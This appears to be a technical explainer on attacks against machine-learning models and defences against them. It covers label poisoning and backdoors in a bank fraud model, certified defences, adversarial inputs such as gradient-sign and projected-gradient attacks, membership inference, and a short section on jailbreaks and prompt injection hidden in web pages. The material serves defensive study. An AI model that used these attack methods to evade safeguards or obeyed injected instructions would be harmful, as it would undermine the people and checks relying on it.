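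The experiment is weak evidence about whether such alarms help. A false label harms the results on later records, so an alarm needn't coincide with it. The model with 13 alarms also had the same accuracy and precision as a model that gives every record the most common label, so it had probably learned very little. Another model had no alarms without false labels and 15 when 40% of the labels were false. Each test was run only once, and even the lowest rate of false labels was far higher than a clerk could achieve.

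Three tests help the bank find the cause of an alarm:

1. **Relabel a sample blind.** Reviewers label the records again from the original evidence, without seeing the stored label or the model's prediction. If they check 50 of the 101 gift-card purchases marked "legitimate" after the attack, they should find about 10 false labels.
2. **Retrain without the suspect source.** The bank removes that source's labels and sees whether the anomaly disappears. It should also try removing the same number of labels from other sources, because having less data can change a model too.
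3. **Repeat with new random seeds.** The bank retrains several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.

| Cause | Blind relabelling | Without the suspect source | New random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | Many labels wrong | Anomaly disappears | Usually stays |
| Ordinary drift | Labels right | Stays | Stays |
| Changed labelling policy | Right under the new rules, wrong under the old | Disappears if only that source changed its rules | Stays |
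| Training randomness | Labels right | May come or go | Appears in some runs only |

These results can be ambiguous, because an attacker may act while payment habits are also changing, and because the effect of false labels can depend on the random seed. Blind relabelling also can't distinguish a dishonest clerk from a careless one, so the bank still needs its log of label changes.

An out-of-date trusted test set can also cause an alarm. If thieves have changed their methods, a good new model may do worse than the old one on last year's frauds. The bank should keep adding recent, independently checked records to the test set and report results on old and new records separately.

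### Responding to an alarm

Finding the cause can take weeks, so the bank should limit the damage first.

1. **Hold the release.** The old model stays in use while the bank investigates. It may miss some new kinds of fraud, but a short delay usually does little harm.
2. **Restore the last good model if the new one is already live.** If the attacker worked slowly, the previous version may be damaged too. The bank should run several stored versions on the current trusted test set and choose one trained before the first suspect label.
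3. **Quarantine the source.** The bank stops using its labels for training but keeps them as evidence. It also sets aside any labels that the damaged model gave to later records.
4. **Relabel and retrain.** Reviewers start with the affected group and then check the source's other labels. The bank retrains from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the attack, then repeats all the tests.

The bank still needs to run the final tests even after removing many false labels. Dey and Islam found that, past a certain point, catching more false labels no longer reduced a backdoor's success rate. Until the new model passes, staff can review gift-card purchases by hand.

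An attacker might also set off alarms to stop the bank from updating its model. Andreina and colleagues describe a similar danger in federated learning, where dishonest participants can vote to reject good updates. The bank should therefore give each investigation a deadline, so that an unexplained alarm can't block updates indefinitely.

### Backdoors that the tests never trigger

All of these comparisons can detect poisoning only if the records used include some that it affects. A backdoored model can classify every trusted record correctly if none of them contains the trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* rates class-by-class tests as able to detect label flipping but not backdoors, though it didn't measure how well they detect either.

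Khan and Abusaqer planted backdoors triggered by a white square. Even with the trigger in 20% of the training images, accuracy on ordinary digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and accuracy on clothing fell by at most 3.3 points.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) compared an obvious attack with a hidden one. Its model learned to recognise new network attacks while rehearsing a stored sample of older traffic, which the attacker altered. Flipping the sample's labels lowered accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, a drop anyone would notice. A backdoor triggered by the timing of data packets left accuracy above 97%, but 95% to 100% of the traffic with the trigger got past the model.

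Ariffin and colleagues say that standard monitoring would miss this backdoor, which is true if the dashboard gives an alarm only when accuracy falls below, say, 95%. But if accuracy really fell from 99.95% to nearly 97%, the model made up to 60 times as many mistakes, and a comparison with the previous version should easily reveal that.

Backdoors made by changing labels alone can also have visible side effects. In Dey and Islam's tests, 1,500 changed labels lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 3 points, or nearly 12 standard errors on 10,000 test images. Smaller attacks are harder to notice. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, 500 changed labels were enough for a working backdoor and lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points. Dey and Islam's results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, so a loss of 0.65 points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

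*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares new training data with an earlier clean set instead of relying on the model's test results. It proves that a successful attack of this kind is always detectable, but only in the sense that its test does better than guessing.

The bank can also test triggers it thinks a thief might use, such as unusual amounts or a particular sequence of small payments. It can't try every combination, and if it misses the right one, the first evidence will probably be complaints from cardholders, which may arrive weeks after the thief starts using the backdoor.

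## Training methods that limit the effect of false labels

Some training methods limit the damage from false labels without identifying which labels are false. A few come with a certificate, a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of training labels change. The evidence for the others comes only from experiments.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

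In partition voting, the bank splits its training records into k parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every new payment. Levine and Feizi (2020) showed in *Deep Partition Aggregation* how to turn the vote count into a certificate.

The bank has to split the records without using their labels, for instance by sorting them by their features and assigning them to the k parts in turn. Changing a label then leaves every record in the same part, so it can affect only one model and one vote. If the split depended on the labels, a change could move a record to another part and affect two votes. The bank must also fix the random numbers used in training so that the other models come out exactly as before.

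Suppose the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The most an attacker can achieve with one label is to switch a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If ties go to the leading answer, it survives m changes as long as

n₁ − m ≥ n₂ + m, which means m ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2

If 50 models vote 38 to 12 for "fraud", the limit is (38 − 12)/2 = 13. Any 13 label changes leave at worst a 25–25 tie, which "fraud" wins, but 14 changes could make it 24–26. (Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, which sometimes lowers the limit by one.)

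The limit cannot exceed k/2, so larger certificates require more models, and each model then learns from fewer labels. Levine and Feizi reduced this trade-off by using the fact that label flipping doesn't change the records. They first trained one network to describe all the training images without using any labels. Each of the k models then only had to learn which labels go with which descriptions. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

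| Models | Label changes that half the test images survive | Accuracy of the vote without an attack | Accuracy of a single model | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% | 47 minutes |
| 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 5.5 hours |

The times are for one graphics processor and don't include the network that describes the images. Increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points, but each prediction then needs 1,000 votes.

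The method is much weaker if the attacker can also add or remove records, because the models can no longer share descriptions learned from all the images. With 50 models, accuracy fell to 70.16%, and for half the test images the prediction was guaranteed to stay the same only up to nine additions or removals. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes a better voting rule for this stronger attacker, which raised the share of images with such a guarantee by up to 4%. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that voting can also protect against backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

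A bank would have to use far fewer models than the image study did. If it has 500 frauds among 100,000 payments, 50 parts would hold about 10 frauds each. With 1,000 parts, at least half would contain no fraud, so the models trained on them would have no examples from which to learn to vote "fraud".

### Averaging over random label changes

Randomised smoothing is an older technique for protecting a model against altered inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies it to training labels instead. With two classes, the idea is to train a model on every set of labels that could result from randomly flipping each training label with probability q. The prediction is the class with the most votes across these models, with each vote weighted by the probability of that model's set of labels.

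An attacker who changes a few labels has little effect on this average, because the random flips might have made the same changes anyway. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that if the winning answer has a share p of the vote, it survives any r label changes with

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.999, the right-hand side is 8.1, so changing any eight training labels would not change the prediction. More noise raises this limit for a given p, but it also makes the vote closer, which lowers p.

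A prediction can be certified against many label changes only if the vote is almost unanimous. For 100 changes at q = 0.3, the losing answer's share would have to be below about 1 in 10³⁰, which nobody could establish by training a sample of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used only linear models fitted by least squares to a fixed set of features. In such a model, the score for a new record is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a limit on the losing share directly, without any random training runs. The extra computation for each prediction grows only in proportion to the number of training records.

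They tested the method on 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker targeting one test prediction at a time could reverse more than 99% of them with at most 23 label changes each. With it, 81.3% of test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so after 23 changes. The defence reduced accuracy more on handwritten ones and sevens, where the smoothed model got 94.5% right without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to stay correct after 175 label changes, less than half the number of changes that Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models could withstand.

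### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Smoothing and voting certificates give lower bounds, so a prediction may withstand many more label changes than they guarantee. The voting certificate, for example, assumes that one false label is always enough to switch a model's vote. An exact certificate gives the minimum number of label changes that would alter the prediction. Computing it requires working out what retraining would produce for every possible choice of false labels, which is infeasible for most neural networks.

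Very wide networks are an exception. The wider the layers, the less each parameter has to move during training, and an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method, which classifies a new record by its similarity to the training records. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel, Q. To calculate it for two records, take the gradient of the network's output for each, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add up the results, and average over the random starting parameters. With a suitable loss, the trained network's score for a new record t is

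score(t) = sum over all training records i of αᵢ × yᵢ × Q(t, i)

where yᵢ is the label, written as +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight that training determines. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so false labels can act only through the y's and α's.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this to produce the first exact certificate for neural networks, in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Their method turns the attacker's choice of labels into an optimisation problem with three yes-or-no variables for each labelled record. The time to solve it can grow exponentially, so they used only 10 or 20 labelled records per class, mainly in networks that classify linked items such as research papers that cite each other. In one test with 20 labels, the most robust network classified 79.1% of papers correctly no matter which single label was changed, compared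 with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links.

In April 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* extended exact certificates to all 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. With strong enough regularisation, every αᵢ has the same value whatever the labels are. The score is then a weighted sum of the labels, so the sorting method described earlier finds the smallest successful attack.

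The same work also improved the certificate for partition voting. The improved method calculates how many label changes each model needs before its vote switches, then finds the fewest changes that would alter the result. If each model in the 38–12 example needed three changes, the attacker would have to change 42 labels to switch the 14 votes needed, so the certificate would be 41 instead of 13.

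On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images were certified against 219 label changes when 10 models were used, and against 173 when 1,000 were used. This is the 26.5% improvement reported in the abstract, and it compares models of the same type. Levine and Feizi certified well above that, at 392 changes, with 1,000 models of another type. The paper plots accuracy without an attack but gives no figure for it, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy was lost to reach 219. The advantage of using few models also depends on strong regularisation, since using more models raised the number of certified changes when regularisation was weak.

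A single network trained on all the data did even better than a vote in several of the tests. Splitting the data can help an attacker, as in the gift-card example. Suppose the bank divides the 200 purchases, 120 of them labelled "fraud", among 40 models that each get five. About 27 of the models will have at least three "fraud" labels and vote to block, so the certificate is (27 − 13)/2 = 7. But around 14 of those 27 have exactly three, so one false label can switch each model's vote. An attacker who knows how the bank split the data can get the purchases approved with eight changes, compared with 21 for a single model.

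These certificates are only approximate for real networks, which have a finite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output very probably differs from that of the infinitely wide one by no more than a constant times ln(w)/√w. This factor is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. Without knowing the constant, the bank can't tell how wide the network needs to be, and it can't be sure of a prediction close to the cut-off. The network in the CIFAR-10 tests was very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, and its inputs were features that another network had learned without labels. The result may therefore not hold for a deep network trained directly on photographs.

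Calculating the improved voting certificates took about 5 seconds per image with 50 models and just under 2 minutes with 500. If a bank handled a million payments a month, calculating certificates for all of them at 5 seconds each would take 58 days, so it would probably do so only for a sample.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Researchers designed it to hide whether a person's record is in a dataset, which also makes it a defence against membership inference. It requires some randomness in training. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

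P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A small ε means that one record makes little difference, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual method is to cap the length of each record's gradient and add random noise at every training step.

To apply the definition to poisoning, let S be all the models that would approve the gift-card purchases. Leaving δ aside, one changed label multiplies the probability of getting such a model by at most e^ε. An attacker who changes k labels takes k such steps, so

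P(approval after k changes) ≤ e^(kε) × P(approval with the original labels)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the original labels give a 1% chance of a model that approves the purchases. One false label can raise this chance to at most 1.1%, and 21 can raise it to at most 8.2%. With 47, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. At ε = 1, this happens with only five. The allowance for exceptions also grows, from δ to δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) after k changes.

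The bound weakens so quickly because it assumes the worst possible effect at every step. The real effect may be much smaller, so Sabanayagam and colleagues classify certificates based on differential privacy as inexact.

A small ε requires a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Noise that hides the effect of one record can also hide the effect of a small group of records, so the model may miss rare kinds of fraud even if nobody has attacked it. Training is also slower, because the program has to compute a separate gradient for each record instead of only the sum of the gradients.

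### Losses that give less weight to poor fits

With cross-entropy, the usual loss, a record affects training most when its label disagrees most with the model's prediction. If the model gives a payment a fraud probability of 0.99 and the label is "legitimate", the gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.99, and training lowers the log-odds. A robust loss reduces this effect. One example is the absolute error, |y − p|, where p is the predicted fraud probability and y is 1 for "fraud" and 0 for "legitimate". The size of its gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 for this payment, a hundredth as large. This loss also has the symmetry required by the proof that random false labels don't change the best classifier.

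A trimmed loss excludes the records that the model fits worst. The bank guesses the number of false labels, m, and fits the model. It then drops the m records with the largest losses, fits the model again to the rest, and repeats this until the dropped records stop changing. This takes several training runs, and if m is too high, the bank also drops correctly labelled records, such as unusual frauds.

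Both losses work best against isolated false labels and do little against the gift-card attack. After 21 labels are changed, the model gives the purchases a fraud probability of 0.495. The loss is then 0.70 for a "fraud" label and 0.68 for a "legitimate" one, so trimming would discard correct fraud labels before any false ones. With absolute error, the best-fitting fraud probability for the segment is 1 while most of its labels are "fraud" and 0 once most are "legitimate", so the same 21 changes would lower it all the way to 0.

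### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training usually means training a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, did the same with altered labels. Their method, FLORAL, starts with a support vector machine and repeats three steps:

1. The program finds the training records with the largest weights αᵢ, which do most to fix the decision boundary.
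2. It flips the labels of a random half of them.
3. It adjusts the model slightly to fit the altered labels, then returns to the original labels and starts again.

These methods are meant to keep a model from depending too heavily on any small set of labels. Bal and colleagues tested one such method on film reviews, using features from the language model RoBERTa, after flipping the labels of the most influential reviews. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled reviews at the end of training.

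| False labels | RoBERTa, fine-tuned as usual | Ordinary support vector machine | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

FLORAL did not reduce accuracy when the labels were correct, and with 40% false labels it beat the fine-tuned model by 9.2 points. But nearly all of that gain came from using a support vector machine. The adversarial training added about half a point, and nothing when 10% of the labels were false.

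FLORAL helped more on an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-moons. With 25% false labels, its final accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine and 64.7% for a neural network. The relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues, which corrects labels by their neighbours, reached 72.1%, about the same as the ordinary support vector machine. On the film reviews with 40% false labels, its accuracy was 70.6%, lower than with no defence.

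These poisoning rates are far higher than a disputes clerk could reach. FLORAL also offers no certificate. Bal and colleagues proved that its training converges under certain conditions, but this doesn't limit how an attacker can change a prediction. Training takes many rounds, and a basic version must compare every pair of records, which is about five billion pairs for 100,000 payments.

### What a certificate for one prediction leaves open

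A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. The guarantee still holds if the attack has already happened. If changing up to 13 of the bank's current labels could not alter a prediction, and the attacker has changed no more than 13, the original labels would have given the same prediction.

Each certificate applies to only one payment. If the predictions for half the test images stay correct after 392 label changes, the rest may already be wrong or may change after far fewer, and an attacker will look for these weaker cases. The bank can send payments with small certificates to staff for review. These will often include purchases from a small or new segment, since no training method can protect a group if the attacker can change most of its labels and the bank has no other evidence.

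Adding up certificates for single predictions exaggerates the total damage, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of false labels for each payment, although the bank trains its model on only one set. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated a collective certificate, which counts how many predictions would stay the same under the worst single set of false labels. On the citation data with 20 labels, certificates for single predictions could not guarantee the prediction for any paper against four false labels. The collective certificate showed that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same under any one such attack, but not which ones.

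## Adversarial inputs: changing what the model is shown

A thief who wants one gift-card purchase approved can alter the purchase until the model wrongly approves it, without needing a clerk to change the bank's labels. Security researchers call this evasion, and Vassilev and colleagues class it with targeted poisoning as an attack on a model's integrity. The attacker needs access to an input but not to the training data. Each altered input causes one wrong decision, whereas a false label can affect every similar payment until the bank retrains on clean data.

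### Many small changes in the worst direction

Write x for the input and δ for the list of changes to its features. The attacker looks for a δ such that

the model's answer for x + δ is wrong, and no feature changes by more than ε

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives this as the standard form of the problem. The limit ε is meant to keep the correct answer the same. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original photograph and the altered one.

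Suppose a fraud model has 1,000 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average absolute value of its weights is 0.01. The attacker moves every feature by 0.05, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative. Every move lowers the score, and the total shift is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

For a payment with a fraud probability of 0.60, this lowers the log-odds from 0.405 to −0.095 and the probability to 0.48, so the bank approves the payment. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.016 if all the weights are equally large.

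*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. The possible shift in the score grows with the number of features, and even a tiny photograph has thousands. A thief has much less freedom, because they can choose the amount and time of a payment but not the card's history. If they controlled only 20 of the 1,000 features, the same changes to those features would shift the score by 0.01.

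### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient to find the worst direction. To estimate the effect of a false label, the earlier calculation used the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is (p − y) × x in the simple fraud formula. For an adversarial input, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the features, (p − y) × w, where w is the list of weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then takes a single step:

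δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

For logistic regression, this is exactly the most harmful change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten threes and sevens, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read the altered digits because the original pixels are nearly all black or white. On all ten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

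The linear argument is less convincing for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output was less linear in the direction of the gradient-sign step than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the argument. The step often works anyway, but an attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent:

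1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Move every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, from ten times to several thousand.

An attacker with a copy of the model can check the result after every step, while the disputes clerk has to wait for the next retraining to find out whether the changed labels worked.

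Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why such changes are easy to find. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network assigned it to a class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" images fill nearly all of the space, any photograph of a dog lies close to one. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer directions were harder to fool, though this correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network safer.

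### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who can't see the model's parameters can still send it queries. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change one feature at a time and see how the score moves. Estimating one gradient this way takes 1,001 queries for an input with 1,000 features. If the model returns only "approved" or "declined", the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired answer and gradually move it towards the input they want to use, checking that the answer stays the same.

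These queries leave evidence in the bank's live traffic, such as thousands of nearly identical payments, but not in the training table. The bank therefore needs to log inputs exactly as the model received them. Adversarial inputs can also lead to false training labels, because a fraud that evades the model and goes undisputed can be labeled legitimate in the next training set.

The attacker can avoid most queries by building a surrogate, a model of their own that does the same job, and designing the input to fool the surrogate. An input that fools one model often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second network to resist their attack, and inputs designed for the original network still fooled it 19.6% of the time. Inputs designed for the second network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. Retraining on clean data removes the effect of false labels, but it may not stop an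 adversarial input from working, because the input may also fool the retrained model.

### Altered traffic signs

Many cars use a camera to read traffic signs, and researchers have designed printed patterns that hide a sign from these systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They designed the patterns using two publicly available sign detectors, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

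Some of the cars recognised only one type of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The researchers ran each one three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. This is an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. However, with only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail every time in one case out of eight.

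Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory partly explains the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it was visible for only a second, so a pattern had to hide the sign throughout the approach. But both successful attacks involved stop signs and a car with this memory, and no attack worked on the one car without it, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The patterns may have transferred poorly to the cars' software.

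### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At each training step, a program attacks the current model to find harmful versions of the training inputs, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives those versions the right answers. The owner is trying to

choose θ to minimise the average, over all training records, of the largest loss(x + δ, y, θ) within the limit ε

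Like label poisoning, this is a bilevel problem, but the order is reversed. The owner chooses the parameters first and the attacker responds to them, whereas in label poisoning the owner trains on labels the attacker has already chosen.

In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Those digits were altered with the single-step attack, and a model must be trained on stronger attacks to withstand projected gradient descent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Their best model also needed 300 million artificial images.

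Adversarial training does not defend against label flipping, because it treats every label as correct. If a fraudulent payment is labelled "legitimate", the program trains the model to approve that payment and everything within ε of it.

### Smoothing over inputs

Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate for an input, much as it does for labels. The noise is added to the input, so the owner trains one model and runs it many times. A program makes thousands of copies of each image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and takes the model's most common prediction across the copies.

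Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a share p of the vote, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that marks off a share p of a bell curve, so it is 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, R is then 0.58.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing each one by about 2.7/255 produces a change of length 0.58, where 1/255 is the smallest step a pixel value can take. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, so this certificate covers only part of that range. More noise would extend the certificate but would also make the images harder to classify. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

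### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. They often relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that gradient masking can stop the usual attacks without reducing the number of inputs that fool the model.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partly. Some of these defences cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image was nearly the same as the original, the attacker could calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. Others made random changes to the input, and the attacker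 could average the gradient over many random draws. The two defences that did not hide the gradient used adversarial training. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 8/255.

Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 of the defences they selected and found that most added no protection at all. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks in their tests, but some had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

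A defence has to withstand every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. The same is true of tests for false labels. Breaking defences may also be getting easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that agents based on language models could break 13% to 21% of real defences without help. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current figure is probably far higher.

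### How robust the best image models are

RobustBench ranks defended image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both gradient and query methods. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks. The table shows the top model for each dataset, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The limit is the most an attack may change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

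| Dataset | Limit on changes | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack | Best undefended model, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

As of July 2026, the ranking included no model newer than 2024, so these were still the best listed results. They are much better than those of undefended models. Salvatore and colleagues tested an undefended model that classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack. Even the best defended model, when attacked, still fails on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise classify correctly, and a better attack could lower its score further.

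A score of 100% is probably impossible on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images and estimated that about 10% no longer looked like their original class. They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% as models and datasets grow. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

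The scores also apply only to small changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four defended ImageNet models, the best of which scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. The researchers then used a search that relied only on the models' outputs to generate 1,008 new images on which two of the models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images where it disagreed with another model, each model matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The researchers chose these images to cause disagreement, so the models would do much better on ordinary photographs.

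### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers can also fool a language model by changing its input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions the model should follow. The text may be hidden in a web page or email that the model reads for someone else, so the attacker need not be the user. An instruction hidden in a web page can work each time a model reads the page. Like other adversarial inputs, these attacks don't change the model's parameters, and evidence of them is in the prompts and documents the model received.

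The main difference between jailbreaks and adversarial images is that a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer changes too. But a language model should refuse to help with a serious crime however the request is worded, so the attacker can write anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes the problem harder to study. Without a limit on the size of the change, such as ε, researchers have no obvious way to compare defences or prove that one works. They also often disagree about which answers count as harmful. Gradients help less with text because words can't change by a small amount, and the best jailbreaks at the time came from people rather than automated searches.

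## Membership inference and model inversion: learning about the training data

Someone who flips labels or disguises a payment wants the bank's model to make a wrong decision. In membership inference and model inversion, the attacker instead leaves the model unchanged and uses it to learn about the people whose records trained it. The attacker may send the model ordinary-looking queries, or may query a stolen or published copy without the owner being able to see it.

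How much membership reveals depends on how the owner chose the records. If a bank trains a model on every payment, learning that a particular payment is in the training data reveals little. But if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the data also learns that the neighbour has the disease. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar medical example.

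### Records that fit too well

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model often fits them better than similar records it has never seen. The simplest attack, by Yeom and colleagues, uses this directly:

answer "member" if loss(x, y) < τ

Here τ is a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on the training records. The attacker needs the record, its correct label and the probability the model assigns to that label.

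In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this loss-based attack on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the photographs with the lowest 1% of losses, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, were members. None of those with the highest 1% of losses were. The attack could hardly ever show that a photograph was in the training data, although it could show that some were not.

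Using a low loss to infer that a record was in the training data fails because some records are easy to classify. A clear picture of a truck has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues (2017) introduced a way for attackers to learn what membership looks like by training models of their own, called shadow models:

1. The attacker collects data like the target's training data and draws many random subsets from it.
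2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each subset, copying the target's design as closely as possible.
3. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, and uses this knowledge to train another classifier. It takes a model's output for a record, along with the record's class, and predicts whether the record was a member.
4. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and passes the output to this classifier.

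This classifier still applies the same rule to every record in a class. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, known as LiRA, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. The attacker trains, say, 256 shadow models on random halves of the data, so that each record is in the training set of half of them.
2. For the record of interest, the attacker takes each shadow model's probability p for the correct label and converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, which probabilities and losses do not.
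3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the log-odds from the models that trained on the record and another to those from the models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the target and divides the height of the first curve by the height of the second at the target's log-odds. A high ratio points to membership.

Suppose the target model gives the correct label the same probability, 0.989, for two photographs, so a loss threshold would treat them alike. This probability is a log-odds of 4.5. The first photograph is unusual. Shadow models that trained on it average 4 and those that didn't average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. The second photograph is easy, with averages of 5.2 and 5.0 and the same standard deviations. Its likelihood ratio is 0.89, which is very slight evidence against membership.

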